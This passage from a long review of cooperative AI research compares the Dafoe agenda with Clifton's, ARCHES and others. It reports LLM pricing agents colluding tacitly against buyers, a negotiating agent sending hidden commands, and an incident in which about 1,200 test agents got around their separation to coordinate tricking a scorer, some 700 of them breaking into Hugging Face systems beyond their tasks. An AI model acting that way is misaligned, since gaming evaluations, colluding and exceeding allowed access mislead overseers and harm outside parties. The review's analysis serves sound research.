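Despite these dangers, Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that large, widespread increases in cooperative ability tend to improve welfare overall. They call this the "Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial" and support it with two theoretical arguments and one historical argument. They present it as a baseline for research, not an established result.

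"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" argues that cooperation benefits the parties to it by definition, and that harm to outsiders is only a second-order effect. It considers it plausible that the direct gains will often outweigh the harm if many people become better at cooperating. But the indirect harm can be larger than the direct gains. If the two sellers agree on any price p up to 100, they gain p(100 − p), while buyers lose that amount plus p²/2. Even at a price of 10, the sellers gain 900 and the buyers lose 950.

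Defenders of the hypothesis could reply that it is about widely spread ability. If the buyers could cooperate too, they could pay the sellers 3,000 to leave the price at zero. The sellers would then have 500 more than they get from colluding, and the buyers would be 750 better off. However, there may be thousands of buyers, each hoping that the others will pay, while each seller only has to trust one other firm. Sellers could also start demanding money in return for not colluding. Improving everyone's ability to cooperate may therefore help small groups much more than large ones. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that the balance depends on the social context and leave the question open.

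The paper's other theoretical argument is that gains in cooperative skill add up, because each party benefits when its partners improve, whereas gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, as when two chess players both train and neither gets an advantage.

Suppose two firms each threaten to damage the other unless it pays 10. If both pay, the payments cancel. But suppose each firm refuses one demand in ten, and the other then carries out its threat, which costs the victim 30 and the threatening firm 5. Each firm then loses an average of 0.1 × (30 + 5) = 3.5. If the firms learn to do twice as much damage to their victims, the average loss rises to 6.5, unless greater fear makes refusals less common. The refusal rate would have to fall to about 5.4% to keep the loss at 3.5. Refusals could also become more common if firms bind themselves to their positions too early, as in a commitment race.

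Unequal power causes trouble even if nobody refuses. If a strong firm can extract 20 from a weak one and the weak firm can extract 2 in return, the strong firm gains a net 18. If both become twice as good at extracting money, the strong firm's net gain rises to 36, and the weak firm's net loss grows by the same amount.

Dafoe and colleagues say that this argument works best when coercion only transfers wealth. For destructive threats they rely on deterrence, and point out that nuclear weapons have made leaders more careful and have not led to more destruction. That record is reassuring but short. Even if the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year, the chance of getting through the 75 years to 2020 without one would have been 47%. Over a century, the same annual risk gives a 63% chance of at least one nuclear war.

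Experiments with language models also give reasons for doubt. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that when agents negotiated as equals, breakdowns in talks largely offset the gains from coercion. This differs from the cancelling in the chess analogy, because both sides lose the deal when talks fail.

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) studied unequal parties in 3,604 simulated games about American pressure on Denmark over Greenland. Its analysis of bargaining between the two countries alone implies that coercion can succeed if no outsider enforces the rules. Cooperation can hold if enough NATO members enforce them. The models cooperated in 87% of English-language games under neutral conditions, but all eight escalated more when the instructions framed the situation coercively. These games don't measure how often real agents will make threats, but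 they suggest that the balance of power and outside enforcement matter more than whether both sides have improved.

Dafoe and colleagues argue from history that large cooperative structures have done better than small parasitic or rivalrous ones. Besides the biological examples above, they point to human tribes that grew into cities and states. They infer that better cooperation will plausibly favour larger and more inclusive groups.

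We mostly see the groups that survived, so to show that large-scale cooperation tends to succeed, we would also need to count the alliances, colonies and states that collapsed. Multicellular life evolved independently several times, so the trend toward larger structures is not just an accident. But the history of life shows only that the largest structures have become larger. It doesn't show that small ones lose, since bacteria are still extremely common.

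A group can also succeed without benefiting its members, let alone its neighbours. Many states grew by conquest, and an empire that defeats its rivals counts as a larger cooperative structure whether or not the conquered people benefit. According to the agenda, rivalry between groups plausibly drove these transitions. The historical argument is therefore the weakest of the three, at least as evidence about welfare. The argument from direct gains is better, but it needs evidence about who will be able to cooperate with whom.

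### Programs that set prices

Researchers have studied harmful cooperation between machines most closely in pricing. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), work on the subject goes back to the late 1990s, when economists and computer scientists began studying programs that search for prices and change their own in response.

The best-known experiment is by Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020), whose work the agenda cites. They had programs repeatedly set prices for competing firms using Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a running estimate of how much each action will earn in each situation. The programs could not communicate and were not told to collude, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one program cut its price, the others responded with low prices for several periods and then gradually raised them again, much like the forgiving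 punishments that sustain cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

Some doubted this would happen in real markets, because Q-learning needs long and costly training and competitors can easily exploit it. Language models don't need that training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, therefore put GPT-4 in the same kind of market, and revised the paper in August 2026 to include newer models.

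Two agents each set the price for one firm over 300 periods. Each could see both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, and could leave notes for itself. The researchers did not tell the agents how demand worked or that the competitor was a program. The main instruction was to maximise long-run profit, and it did not suggest colluding or avoiding price wars.

One version of the instructions repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The other reminded it that a lower price than the competitor's usually means more sales. Fish and colleagues ran each version 21 times. Prices in the last 50 periods were above the competitive level with both versions, but substantially higher with the first (p < 0.00001). The first version also brought profits close to those of a monopolist who owned both firms.

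Under the paper's demand formula, each unit costs 1 to make, and the competitive price is about 1.47, above cost because the products differ slightly. The monopoly price is about 1.92. Raising the price from the competitive to the monopoly level earns the two firms about 23 more per period and, by the usual measure for this kind of demand, costs the buyers about 39. As in the simpler market, the buyers lose more than the colluding firms gain.

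High prices alone don't prove that the agents were colluding, since an agent that was bad at competing might also charge too much. Some runs ended with prices above the monopoly level, which helps neither firm. But Fish and colleagues chose GPT-4 because it did best at setting a monopolist's price. They also found that the agents tended to respond to a competitor's price cut with lower prices for several periods, and to a price rise with higher ones.

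To find out why, Fish and colleagues restarted the simulations at an early period and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had without the change. Because everything else in the market stayed the same, this is unusually good evidence that concern about a price war can raise prices. It is less clear how much this concern explains the agents' ordinary behaviour, since only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in their plans mentioned a price war. Fish and colleagues call it a contributing factor.

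The main result also held when demand was noisy or uneven, when the firms used different pricing agents, and with a newer model, GPT-5.2. *Institutional AI* mentions a 2024 study in which firms run by language models could choose what to produce and divided the markets between them, again without communicating directly.

All of this took place in small simulated markets, where no new competitor could enter and undercut both firms. But according to Fish and colleagues, airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have recently adopted pricing tools that use generative AI, so the question now applies to real markets. Buyers can pay more even if the firms don't intend to collude and the agents don't agree to, and a regulator who reads the agents' instructions may find nothing wrong with them.

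### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had worked together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings.

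OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had been trying to cheat because a fault in the test had made their tasks impossible. They came to share the goal of tricking the program that scored their work. They divided the labour, with one agent handing out many of the jobs, and developed norms for telling each other to wait or stop. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest.

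The attack grew out of these projects and seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. About 700 agents joined it, even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Greenblatt (2026) adds in a summary of the investigation that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

METR found that the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone. Their cooperation also harmed a company that had no part in the test. This is strong evidence for the concern in the agenda that cooperation among machines can harm outsiders. The harm occurred outside a simulation and without anyone intending it.

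The case is weaker evidence about cooperation between agents whose interests conflict. Most of these agents had nearly the same goal, so they had little reason to lie to each other or break promises. Their willingness to risk their own tasks is somewhat stronger evidence, though a success could have helped all of them. The investigators also warn that their data left out a small part of the activity, and that they had to rely heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse the rest.

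This case exposes a weakness in the argument from direct gains, though one harmful case can't refute a hypothesis about what widespread cooperation does on balance. That argument works only if the cooperating parties' welfare counts. When two firms collude, their owners at least get the money. But when a test agent cheats to get a better score, OpenAI gets a misleading result and no person benefits, so there is no gain to set against the harm unless the agents' own welfare matters.

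### Favouring the safer skills

Dafoe and colleagues respond to the downsides by asking which abilities help cooperation much more than coercion, so that researchers can concentrate on those. They suggest that cheap talk may be one, because an agent can ignore messages that don't help it. Other candidates are trusted mediators, reputation systems, hardware that can verify observations, and norms against lying. They also ask whether multilateral commitments, such as contracts, are safer than unilateral ones, and they want test environments that would reveal how ready an agent is to coerce others.

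Some of these candidates look less safe on closer inspection. The negotiating agent that sent its opponents hidden commands showed that language models can't always ignore a harmful message. Reputation systems help honest traders, but the agenda also lists them among the things that help criminals. Requiring everyone's signature on a contract protects the signers from coercion, but it doesn't prevent collusion, since the two sellers would willingly sign a contract that fixed the price at 50.

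Clifton and Sammy Martin, who also had ties to the Center on Long-Term Risk, turned the idea into a general principle in a seminar in March 2022. They called it "differential progress on cooperative intelligence" in their abstract, which appears in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Directions in Cooperative AI* (2022). They argued that the foundation should support skills that reliably raise social welfare, rather than skills that are also dangerously useful for causing harm. Their examples of abilities that could do both were understanding others and making commitments, which are central to the agenda. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) later connected their principle with the agenda's examples, such as trusted mediators and hardware that verifies observations.

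The Cooperative AI Foundation has adopted the principle in its funding policy. It favors abilities that raise welfare in many different environments over abilities that also help with deception, manipulation or disempowering others.

Applying this test requires deciding which environments to include. An enforceable contract between two players raises total welfare by 2 in the agenda's Prisoner's Dilemma and lowers it by 1,250 in the market with two sellers, though the units differ, so the sizes of these effects can't be compared. Whether contracts count as a safe skill therefore depends on how often each kind of situation arises and how much is at stake in it, and nobody has good figures for either. Clifton and Martin recognised that progress of this kind has to be defined and measured, and described their own work on it as early-stage. In a later call for research, the Cooperative AI Foundation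 still asked to what extent differential development is possible.

One defence of the field is that other people will develop the dangerous abilities anyway. *Three things that confused me as a beginner*, a forum post about Cooperative AI, takes this view and describes the field's job as studying these abilities and steering them towards good uses. The attack on Hugging Face supports the premise, since the agents became good at working together without help from a research programme on cooperation. But if such abilities will appear whatever the field does, its work on them adds little benefit as well as little danger, and the case for the field then depends on whether it can influence how they are used.

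In *Cooperation*, a section of his textbook on AI safety, the researcher Dan Hendrycks raises a problem that steering away from coercion would not solve. He accepts that cooperation between AI systems seems necessary if they are to work autonomously, but warns that the mechanisms behind it could work against people. If competition between groups drives cooperation, AI systems may come to favour each other over humans. They may also prefer each other as partners because humans are slower to return favours.

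The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma shows how speed could affect whom an AI system cooperates with. With the agenda's payoffs and permanent retaliation, cooperation is worthwhile if the discount factor is at least 1/3. Suppose an AI system discounts by 0.9 for each round it plays with another AI system. If a round with a human takes eleven times as long, the discount factor for that round is 0.9¹¹, or about 0.31. The system then has a reason to cooperate with other machines and defect against people, even though it has made no threats and the payoffs are the same in both cases. A research programme that only sorted skills into cooperative and coercive ones would miss this danger. Whether future systems will discount this way is uncertain, and their designers could give them other reasons to treat people well.

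Hendrycks also considers a powerful AI system that enforces rules on the others, which might be a good defence against malicious or power-seeking machines. Groups of cooperating systems might play a similar role if together they were stronger than the system they had to restrain. The 700 agents that joined the attack are not an encouraging precedent for machines policing each other, though they had similar goals and had not been assigned to do so. An enforcer strong enough to succeed would be hard for people to control, so Hendrycks insists that its relationship with humanity be transparent and benefit both sides.

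## How does the agenda relate to earlier worries about conflict between AI systems?

AI safety researchers were writing about cooperation between AI systems before Dafoe and colleagues published their agenda, mostly because they feared what would happen if cooperation failed. Jesse Clifton, whose analysis of the ultimatum game appears above, wrote the most detailed account. The Effective Altruism Foundation published it in December 2019 as a series titled *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, which includes sections on credibility and bargaining. The series now carries the name of the Center on Long-Term Risk.

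### What Clifton meant by a cooperation failure

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least roughly as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Clifton writes about "cooperation failures" among those who have it, by which he means potentially catastrophic inefficiencies. An outcome is inefficient if all the parties would have preferred another that was available. Cooperation failures include destructive conflict, coercion, and social dilemmas that destroy value over long periods. They could occur between two governments with powerful but narrow AI tools as well as between independent AI systems. Clifton expects the losses from failed bargains to grow, perhaps massively, as the parties become more capable.

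Much of his analysis comes from the study of war. He starts from the Fearon–Powell thesis about information and commitment problems, and adapts an example from Powell in which two countries simulate a war instead of fighting it. Suppose they dispute a territory worth 100 to each, the first country would win a war 70% of the time, and each would lose 20 by fighting. The first expects 70 − 20 = 50 from war and the second 30 − 20 = 10. If both trust a simulator that gives the first country the same 70% chance, they could run it once and give the winner the whole territory. The first would then expect 70 and the second 30, which is 20 more for each than they expect from war.

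The simulator needs accurate information about both armies, but each country wants to look stronger than it is. The loser may also refuse to accept the result, as with the coin toss for a throne. One reader pointed out that the risk of refusal disappears if the countries can divide the territory. Clifton replied that it returns when one side is growing stronger.

### Threats and extreme suffering

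The Center on Long-Term Risk writes in its preface to the series that it is mainly concerned with s-risks, the risks of events that cause suffering on a cosmically significant scale. An earlier definition required suffering that vastly exceeded all suffering on Earth so far. A commenter objected that this would cover an intergalactic civilisation that spent 0.01% of its resources on simulations containing suffering creatures, even if everyone else was flourishing. The group now compares the suffering an event would cause with the suffering one would otherwise expect in the future, counting only suffering that people's actions can affect.

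Threats could give an AI system a reason to cause suffering on that scale. A system indifferent to people might kill them while pursuing some other goal, but it would otherwise gain nothing by making them suffer. If one party cares about the suffering of others, an opponent can threaten to cause that suffering unless it gets what it wants. If the first party refuses, the opponent may carry out the threat so that others will believe the next one. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers such threats, made by powerful AI agents or by people with AI's help, potentially among the largest sources of expected suffering. Rohin Shah agreed in a comment on the preface that conflict and threats were the most plausible route to such an outcome.

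This argument supplies a motive that would otherwise be missing, but it is a much weaker guide to probability, since someone has to make the threat, the target has to refuse, and the threatener has to carry it out at some loss. Clifton suggested studying ransomware, hostage-taking and extortion rackets to learn what makes targets vulnerable and what threateners lose by making threats. He was unsure how much these cases would reveal about transformative AI, but thought they might be more relevant where people still take part in the decisions.

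### Credibility and bargaining

Clifton devoted a section of his agenda to credibility because AI systems may be able to rewrite themselves, build successors and check each other's inner workings. He wanted to develop program equilibrium, among other theories, for such agents. He compared agents that can read each other's code to countries that inspect each other's military forces, and suggested learning from the Treaty on Open Skies, which lets its members fly over one another's territory.

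Openness can prevent dangerous commitments or encourage them. A country that watches its rival closely may notice an attempt to build a doomsday device in time to avoid making an incompatible commitment of its own. But in the game of Chicken, a driver has more reason to throw away the steering wheel if the other driver can see it. Clifton asked when each effect would be stronger. He also noted that laws enforce many promises but don't typically let people arrange to be locked up if they fail to carry out a threat. If technology let anyone commit to anything, this limit on threats would disappear.

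Clifton calls a set of strategies a peaceful bargaining mechanism if it avoids destructive conflict and every party prefers it to strategies that lead to such conflict. One proposal is for an agent to adopt an extra goal, called a surrogate goal, so that opponents will threaten that goal instead of what the agent really cares about. A later overview from the Center on Long-Term Risk, also by Clifton, gives the example of preventing anyone from pressing a certain harmless button.

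Suppose an extortionist demands 10 from a company and threatens to destroy its records, which would cost the company 100 and the extortionist 5. The company pays 80% of the time, and the extortionist carries out the threat whenever it refuses. On average, the company loses

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28,

and the extortionist gains 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7. Now suppose the company puts an AI system in charge, and the system treats a press of the button as just as bad as losing the records. The extortionist threatens to press the button and the system still pays 80% of the time. When it refuses, the extortionist presses the button and no harm is done. If pressing it costs nothing, the company now loses 8 on average and the extortionist gains 8, so both are better off.

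The company still pays as often as before, so the surrogate goal limits the damage from extortion without preventing it. Extortion is also slightly more profitable, which could encourage more attempts. The company would be worse off only if attempts became more than 3.5 times as common. A harder problem is convincing the extortionist that the system will respond to the button as it would to the records. An extortionist who doubts this would do better to threaten the records. Caspar Oesterheld's formal version, the safe Pareto improvement, relies on agents being transparent to each other.

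Clifton also asked whether research like his could do harm. He worried that insights into credible commitment might make threats more common or more effective, and he cited criticism that some uses of formal models in Cold War strategy had been harmful. The 2020 agenda raised the same worry about commitment a year later.

### ARCHES and the case for studying many systems

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Andrew Critch and David Krueger came to similar problems from a concern with human extinction. Their report is dated 11 June 2020, six months before the Cooperative AI paper. They focused on extinction, rather than global catastrophes in general, because it is a fairly concrete outcome that people broadly agree is important to avoid. They thought AI could cause extinction without reaching human-level intelligence.

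Critch and Krueger describe 29 directions for technical research and discuss how each might do harm. They sort the directions by how many human stakeholders delegate tasks and how many AI systems carry out those tasks.

| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| One human stakeholder | 12 directions | 8 directions |
| Several human stakeholders | 5 directions | 4 directions |

The first cell, with one stakeholder and one system, covers familiar alignment problems such as learning a person's preferences and shutting a system down safely. Critch and Krueger question whether solving these problems would be enough. The dangerous scenarios they describe include uncoordinated development of powerful AI and unsafe races between developers. Two rival laboratories could be in the same position as the builders with loyal assistants. Systems that did exactly what their owners wanted would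 help both laboratories skip safety tests to finish first.

This is a strong argument for studying relations between several people and several systems, though that cell contains only four directions. The number of directions is a poor measure of importance, because progress on cases with one person and one system, such as better preference learning, may help with the harder cases.

ARCHES also shows how little contact there was between people working on these problems. Critch and Krueger wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. Their introduction lists five related safety agendas but omits Clifton's, which had appeared six months earlier and concerned disasters on a comparable scale. Clifton emphasized conflict and suffering rather than extinction, so their claim may still have been correct as they meant it.

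### What if AI systems cooperate too easily?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on the forum LessWrong, argued in 2019 that AI systems might coordinate much more cheaply than people. Suppose two systems each have an explicit utility function, a formula that gives every outcome a score. They could build a successor with the formula

U = wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂,

where U₁ and U₂ are their own formulas and w is the weight given to the first. If they then hand over everything they control, only one agent is left, so neither can break the agreement. Among systems that merge in this way, large conflicts would end, and laws and norms might become obsolete.

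People can't merge their values like this, so groups of AI systems that can might outcompete them. Such groups might also outcompete AI systems whose designers made them safe by a method that prevents merging. For example, a system that is still learning what its owner wants has no finished formula to contribute. Dai concluded that safety methods should preserve the ability of AI systems to cooperate.

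The weakest assumption in this argument is that powerful AI systems will have explicit utility functions, which they may not. The economist Robin Hanson also objected that agents with exactly the same values can still coordinate badly, since they may not know that their values match or what the others plan to do. Before two systems can merge, they have to agree on w, which is a bargaining problem of the kind Clifton describes. Each also has to be sure that the other isn't withholding anything.

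Dai had a more general argument that doesn't need formulas. AI designers can explore many more kinds of mind than evolution has produced, and some of those minds will be much better at coordinating. Competition should favour them. A critic replied that evolution also rewards organisms that benefit from cooperation without contributing to it. Dai answered that he meant cooperation with a mechanism to ensure it is mutual. This answers the objection, but the argument then depends on such mechanisms being reliable and using few resources.

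Clifton's and Dai's worries are compatible. AI systems might merge easily with some systems and fight others, and in either case they might leave people out of the deals.

### Comparing the two agendas

"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" and Clifton's agenda use many of the same tools. Both use the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and Chicken, take their account of conflict from Fearon and Powell, and treat bargaining, credibility and commitment as central. They differ mainly in their aims and intended readers.

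| | Clifton | Critch and Krueger | Dafoe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Catastrophic conflict, especially extreme suffering | Human extinction | Gains in joint welfare at every scale |
| Main audience | AI safety and strategy researchers | AI researchers already interested in existential safety | AI researchers generally |
| Misaligned machines | Included | Included | Mostly left to alignment research |

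Dafoe and colleagues wrote for a machine learning workshop, and their examples range from friends comparing calendars to nuclear war. They mention disasters to show what better cooperation could achieve, and they do not argue from human extinction. This made the subject accessible to researchers who had never thought about existential risk or who considered it too speculative. But someone who read only their paper would not learn why Clifton thought executed threats, one class of failure, deserved special attention.

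Motive can also change which tools seem worth building. Suppose a new commitment device lets people make deals worth 10 units of welfare in total, but raises the chance that someone carries out a threat causing 10,000 units of damage from 0.1% to 0.2%. Expected damage rises by 10 units, so someone who adds up welfare would be indifferent, but someone who gives extreme suffering ten times as much weight would count that damage as 100 and reject the device.

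Clifton's agenda covers some questions that the later paper largely leaves aside. He asked whether AI systems aligned with people could cooperate with misaligned ones, and whether misalignment was more likely to be extreme or a "near miss". An extremely misaligned system, with goals unrelated to people, would have no reason to keep them alive to suffer. A near miss, such as a system that valued human life but misunderstood what makes it good, might keep many people alive in terrible conditions. Clifton gave near misses as an example of a danger more salient to people who focus on suffering. He also asked whether a single dominant power would be safer than several competing ones. It seemed to him that it would be, at least once established, but he warned that research on international relations suggests a more complicated answer.

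### What the documents show about influence

Dafoe and colleagues mention one safety agenda, ARCHES, in a footnote. They cite nothing by Clifton, Dai or Kokotajlo, who had written about commitment races. They do cite Critch's work on program equilibrium and *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the dangers of advanced AI.

The acknowledgements show closer contact with the safety community. They list 25 people thanked for input and discussion, including Critch, Bostrom and Shah, but not Clifton. Three people receive special thanks: the alignment researcher Jan Leike, Chris Summerfield, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on existential risk. The acknowledgements are evidence that these people discussed the project or commented on it, but they don't show which ideas came from whom.

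Clifton also referred to earlier work by people who later co-wrote the 2020 paper. He wrote that his interests overlapped with Dafoe's 2018 research agenda on AI governance, and he cited experiments on social dilemmas by Leibo, Hughes and others. The first draft of the 2020 paper dates from August 2019, four months before Clifton's series appeared. Both drew on the same published research about war, commitment and learning agents, which is enough to explain most of the resemblance without either having copied the other.

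### Would AI systems learn to cooperate anyway?

Safety researchers disagreed about how much of their effort should go into cooperation. In November 2020, Critch published an essay that ranked areas of AI research by their relevance to existential safety. One objection to giving cooperation a high rank is that ordinary incentives will produce it. A company whose agents can't make good deals will lose money, so it has a strong reason to improve them. More intelligent systems should also be better at finding agreements that benefit both sides.

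Shah had a different objection to Clifton's agenda. In his comments on the preface from the Center on Long-Term Risk, he accepted that the agenda made sense for someone who thinks extreme suffering matters far more than extinction. For others, he expected different technical research to do more good, because a system that doesn't care about people seemed to him both more likely and easier to address. A commenter replied that, whatever their ethical views, people who oversee AI systems will need to know when to believe the systems' commitments. Shah still would not recommend the work as technical safety research, but he could imagine it being quite important for strategy.

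In the Center on Long-Term Risk's overview, Clifton responds to the view that capable systems will solve the problem themselves. He concedes that cooperation is often useful, that superintelligent agents will often find ways to achieve it, and that people with aligned AI assistants would be better placed to work on it. But he argues that alignment might fail before such assistants exist, or competition might leave them too little time. Even aligned assistants would have to bargain over the design of their successors, and doing this badly could lock in habits that make later bargaining fail. This last reply is the most persuasive, because it applies even if alignment succeeds and later systems are highly intelligent.

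An experiment described in the same overview gives a more specific reason to doubt that incentives are enough. Stastny and colleagues at the Center on Long-Term Risk studied games with several cooperative outcomes that the players rank differently. They used LOLA, in which each agent considers how its behaviour will affect what the other learns, and paired agents from separate training runs to imitate agents from different companies. These agents still cooperated in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but in repeated Bach or Stravinsky they often reached outcomes that were worse for both than another available outcome.

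This might happen with two fair-minded agents. Suppose each gets 2 from attending its favourite concert with the other, 1 from attending the other concert together, and 0 if they go to different ones. Two companies train their agents to take turns, but one company's agents start with Bach and the other's start with Stravinsky. Each agent averages 1.5 with a copy of itself, so it would get an excellent score in its own company's tests. But when agents from the two companies meet, they choose different concerts every time and get nothing.

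Stastny and colleagues propose a partial solution, in which agents learn several ways to divide the gains and then follow a procedure for choosing between them. Language models can also talk, so they could easily settle which concert comes first. Talking would help less if the companies had trained their agents to insist on different ideas of a fair split. The experiment used simple games, so it is weak evidence about current systems, but it supports the same warning about self-play as the Overcooked experiment.

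Market incentives will probably produce agents that are good at everyday deals. These incentives are less likely to produce common standards for bargaining, since a company gains little by adopting one alone. They are also less likely to prevent rare disasters that mostly harm others. Clifton's overview therefore suggests that developers coordinate on how their agents will bargain. His argument that work is being neglected is strongest for this kind of work, though he noted that the Cooperative AI agenda and ARCHES were bringing more attention even to it.

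The Center on Long-Term Risk holds that more cooperative AI systems would be "robustly valuable for everybody" who wants to shape the long-run future. Conflict could cause extinction, make other disasters more likely or waste resources that a civilisation needs to flourish, so people don't have to share the group's focus on suffering to want less conflict. Clifton says, however, that preventing catastrophic conflict is more clearly important for those who share that focus. The Center's claim is convincing if it means that systems should aim to avoid ruinous outcomes, but less convincing for particular abilities, as the example of the commitment device shows.

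People who agree on the goal may also disagree about how to train for it, for example about whether to use the competition between groups that Dafoe and colleagues suggested. Clifton's overview lists ways evolution may have led people to value harming others for its own sake, for example because groups benefited when their members attacked outsiders. Clifton warns that training AI agents through competition with each other could create similar pressures. An agent trained this way might cooperate very well with its own group and still want to hurt the other side, even when a deal would serve the agent better.

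## How was the agenda received, and who took it up?

The agenda's clearest effect was on funding. On 4 May 2021, the *Nature* commentary announced a new charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation, to support research on the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI. The foundation named its backer as the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit focused on future generations' quality of life, which committed $15 million. (The backer is now called Macroscopic Ventures, according to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation*.) GovAI credits the paper with bringing the foundation about. GovAI was Dafoe's own institute, but an early page from the foundation supports the claim by listing five prospective trustees: Dafoe, Hadfield and Horvitz, who co-wrote the commentary; Dario Amodei, who helped organise the 2020 workshop; and Ruairi Donnelly.

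According to its *Announcements*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's first major grant was $500,000 for a new laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University led by Vincent Conitzer. The Swiss backer added another $3 million. A further $200,000 supported Christian Schroeder de Witt at Oxford, who works mainly on multi-agent reinforcement learning and how people interact with AI.

The Cooperative AI Foundation later funded work further from machine learning. Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, received a grant to find practical ways of measuring how well AI systems can coerce others, a problem the agenda raised. Finale Doshi-Velez at Harvard received $213,707 for work on AI in humanitarian negotiation. She had separately reached a view similar to the agenda's in the 2020 white paper on AI and cooperation, which she co-wrote.

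These grants don't show what the recipients would have done without the money. Conitzer had already published a paper in 2019 on how to design the preferences, beliefs and identities of AI agents.

### What the name did

The authors hoped that naming the field would bring scattered researchers together. In online notes on the paper from March 2021, one reader wrote, "It becomes real once you give it a name." The reader had been interested in multi-agent learning, safety and human preferences for some time and now had one heading for them. They also worried that machines might become very good at predicting how people react in a game while remaining poor at understanding values or earning trust, and could then hold great power without being open to correction.

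The Center on Long-Term Risk had been working on conflict between AI systems before the agenda appeared. By the time of the *Nature* commentary, Shah was writing in *Alignment Newsletter* that the general theme of the center's recent work was cooperative AI, with a focus on averting s-risks. One of the proposals he summarised was Clifton's, about agents that disagree about what game they are playing.

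Suppose two companies' agents are negotiating over a joint project and both want an equal split. Agent A expects the project to earn 100 and asks for a fixed payment of 50. Agent B expects 60 and offers 30, so they reach no deal, although they agree on what is fair. Clifton proposes that they first talk until they share a model of the game, then bargain. If they settle on the average forecast of 80, B pays 40. But A could claim to expect 140, which would raise the average to 100 and the payment to 50. To limit such lying, each agent must refuse to continue if the other's model is too far from its own. This also rules out some deals between honest agents that have very different information.

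The agenda called for a technically precise scope, but *Three things that confused me as a beginner* reports that people in the field still had no single definition of cooperative AI and were discussing where its boundaries should lie. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, for example, uses the label more narrowly than the agenda does.

Course slides from the University of Waterloo (2025) still define understanding, commitment and institutions, three of the agenda's four headings, much as the agenda does. They illustrate understanding with a self-driving car that has to deal safely with unpredictable road users. The slides present research by Kate Larson, who co-wrote the agenda, so they continue the agenda's own work rather than show independent uptake.

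### Three routes to a safer world

Shah gave the agenda its most useful early assessment from the safety side. His *Alignment Newsletter* covered the paper in issue 133, in January 2021, under the title "Building machines that can cooperate (with humans, institutions, or other machines)", and covered the *Nature* commentary in issue 150. He wrote in a personal capacity, but he had ties to the project, since he worked at DeepMind and the agenda's authors had thanked him for his input.

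In issue 150, Shah asked how the research might reduce existential risk, and saw three ways:

- An AI system that cooperates well with any kind of agent should be less likely to fall into conflict, failed bargains or commitment races.
- A system that cooperates well with humans in particular should be easier to align with its principal, and should get on better with other people too.
- A system that helps others cooperate could reduce dangers such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change.

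He thought all three would make the world better in expectation, but pointed readers to arguments against this. He felt best about helping others cooperate, because it seemed to have the most room for improvement. That preference is reasonable, since people already fail to cooperate on a very large scale, whereas AI systems in 2021 had few occasions to cooperate with each other. Helping others cooperate is also the hardest of the three to test, because an experiment can show that a machine helped a group draft a statement but not that it made a war less likely.

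Shah found it plausible but not obvious that multi-agent reinforcement learning, the approach favoured in the commentary, was the way to build generally cooperative agents. As an alternative, he suggested training a large language model on text, then using human judgments to fine-tune it to be cooperative. He was most excited about working out which research bets to make.

### From grid worlds to language models

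The agenda called for training environments in which cooperative skill was necessary, learnable and measurable. The best-known response is Melting Pot, a set of more than 80 tests for agents trained by multi-agent reinforcement learning. Leibo and Graepel, who co-wrote the agenda, released it in 2021 with other researchers at DeepMind. The tests cover social dilemmas, sharing resources, dividing up tasks and returning favours.

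Researchers first train their agents in one of Melting Pot's games, with any co-players they choose. They then put the agents into the same game with unfamiliar partners, which DeepMind trained beforehand to behave in particular ways, and measure how much reward their own agents earn. This avoids the problem with self-play agents in Overcooked, which scored well with familiar partners but poorly with new ones. When the DeepMind team tested standard learning methods this way, they found weaknesses that the training scores had not revealed. A later version called Molten Pot asks agents to learn from about a terabyte of recorded play in five of the games, without practising. These agents also do much worse as their social surroundings become more complex.

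Melting Pot scores agents by reward rather than joint welfare, so an agent can do well in some tests by exploiting its partners. The tests are useful for measuring general social skill, but they can't by themselves separate cooperative skill from other social skills.

Concordia, also from DeepMind, applied the same idea to agents built on language models. The agents describe their intended actions in ordinary sentences, and another model acts as narrator and determines what happens. The Cooperative AI Foundation and DeepMind used it to run a contest at NeurIPS in 2024. Entrants submitted agents that had to deal with unfamiliar partners and situations, such as haggling over goods, agreeing on a pub with friends, or deciding whether to join a strike. The organisers found large gaps between what the agents could do and what reliable cooperation requires, especially where an agent had to persuade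 others or enforce a norm. The models of 2024 were much weaker than today's, so the result is weak evidence about current agents, but the same method can be used to test them.

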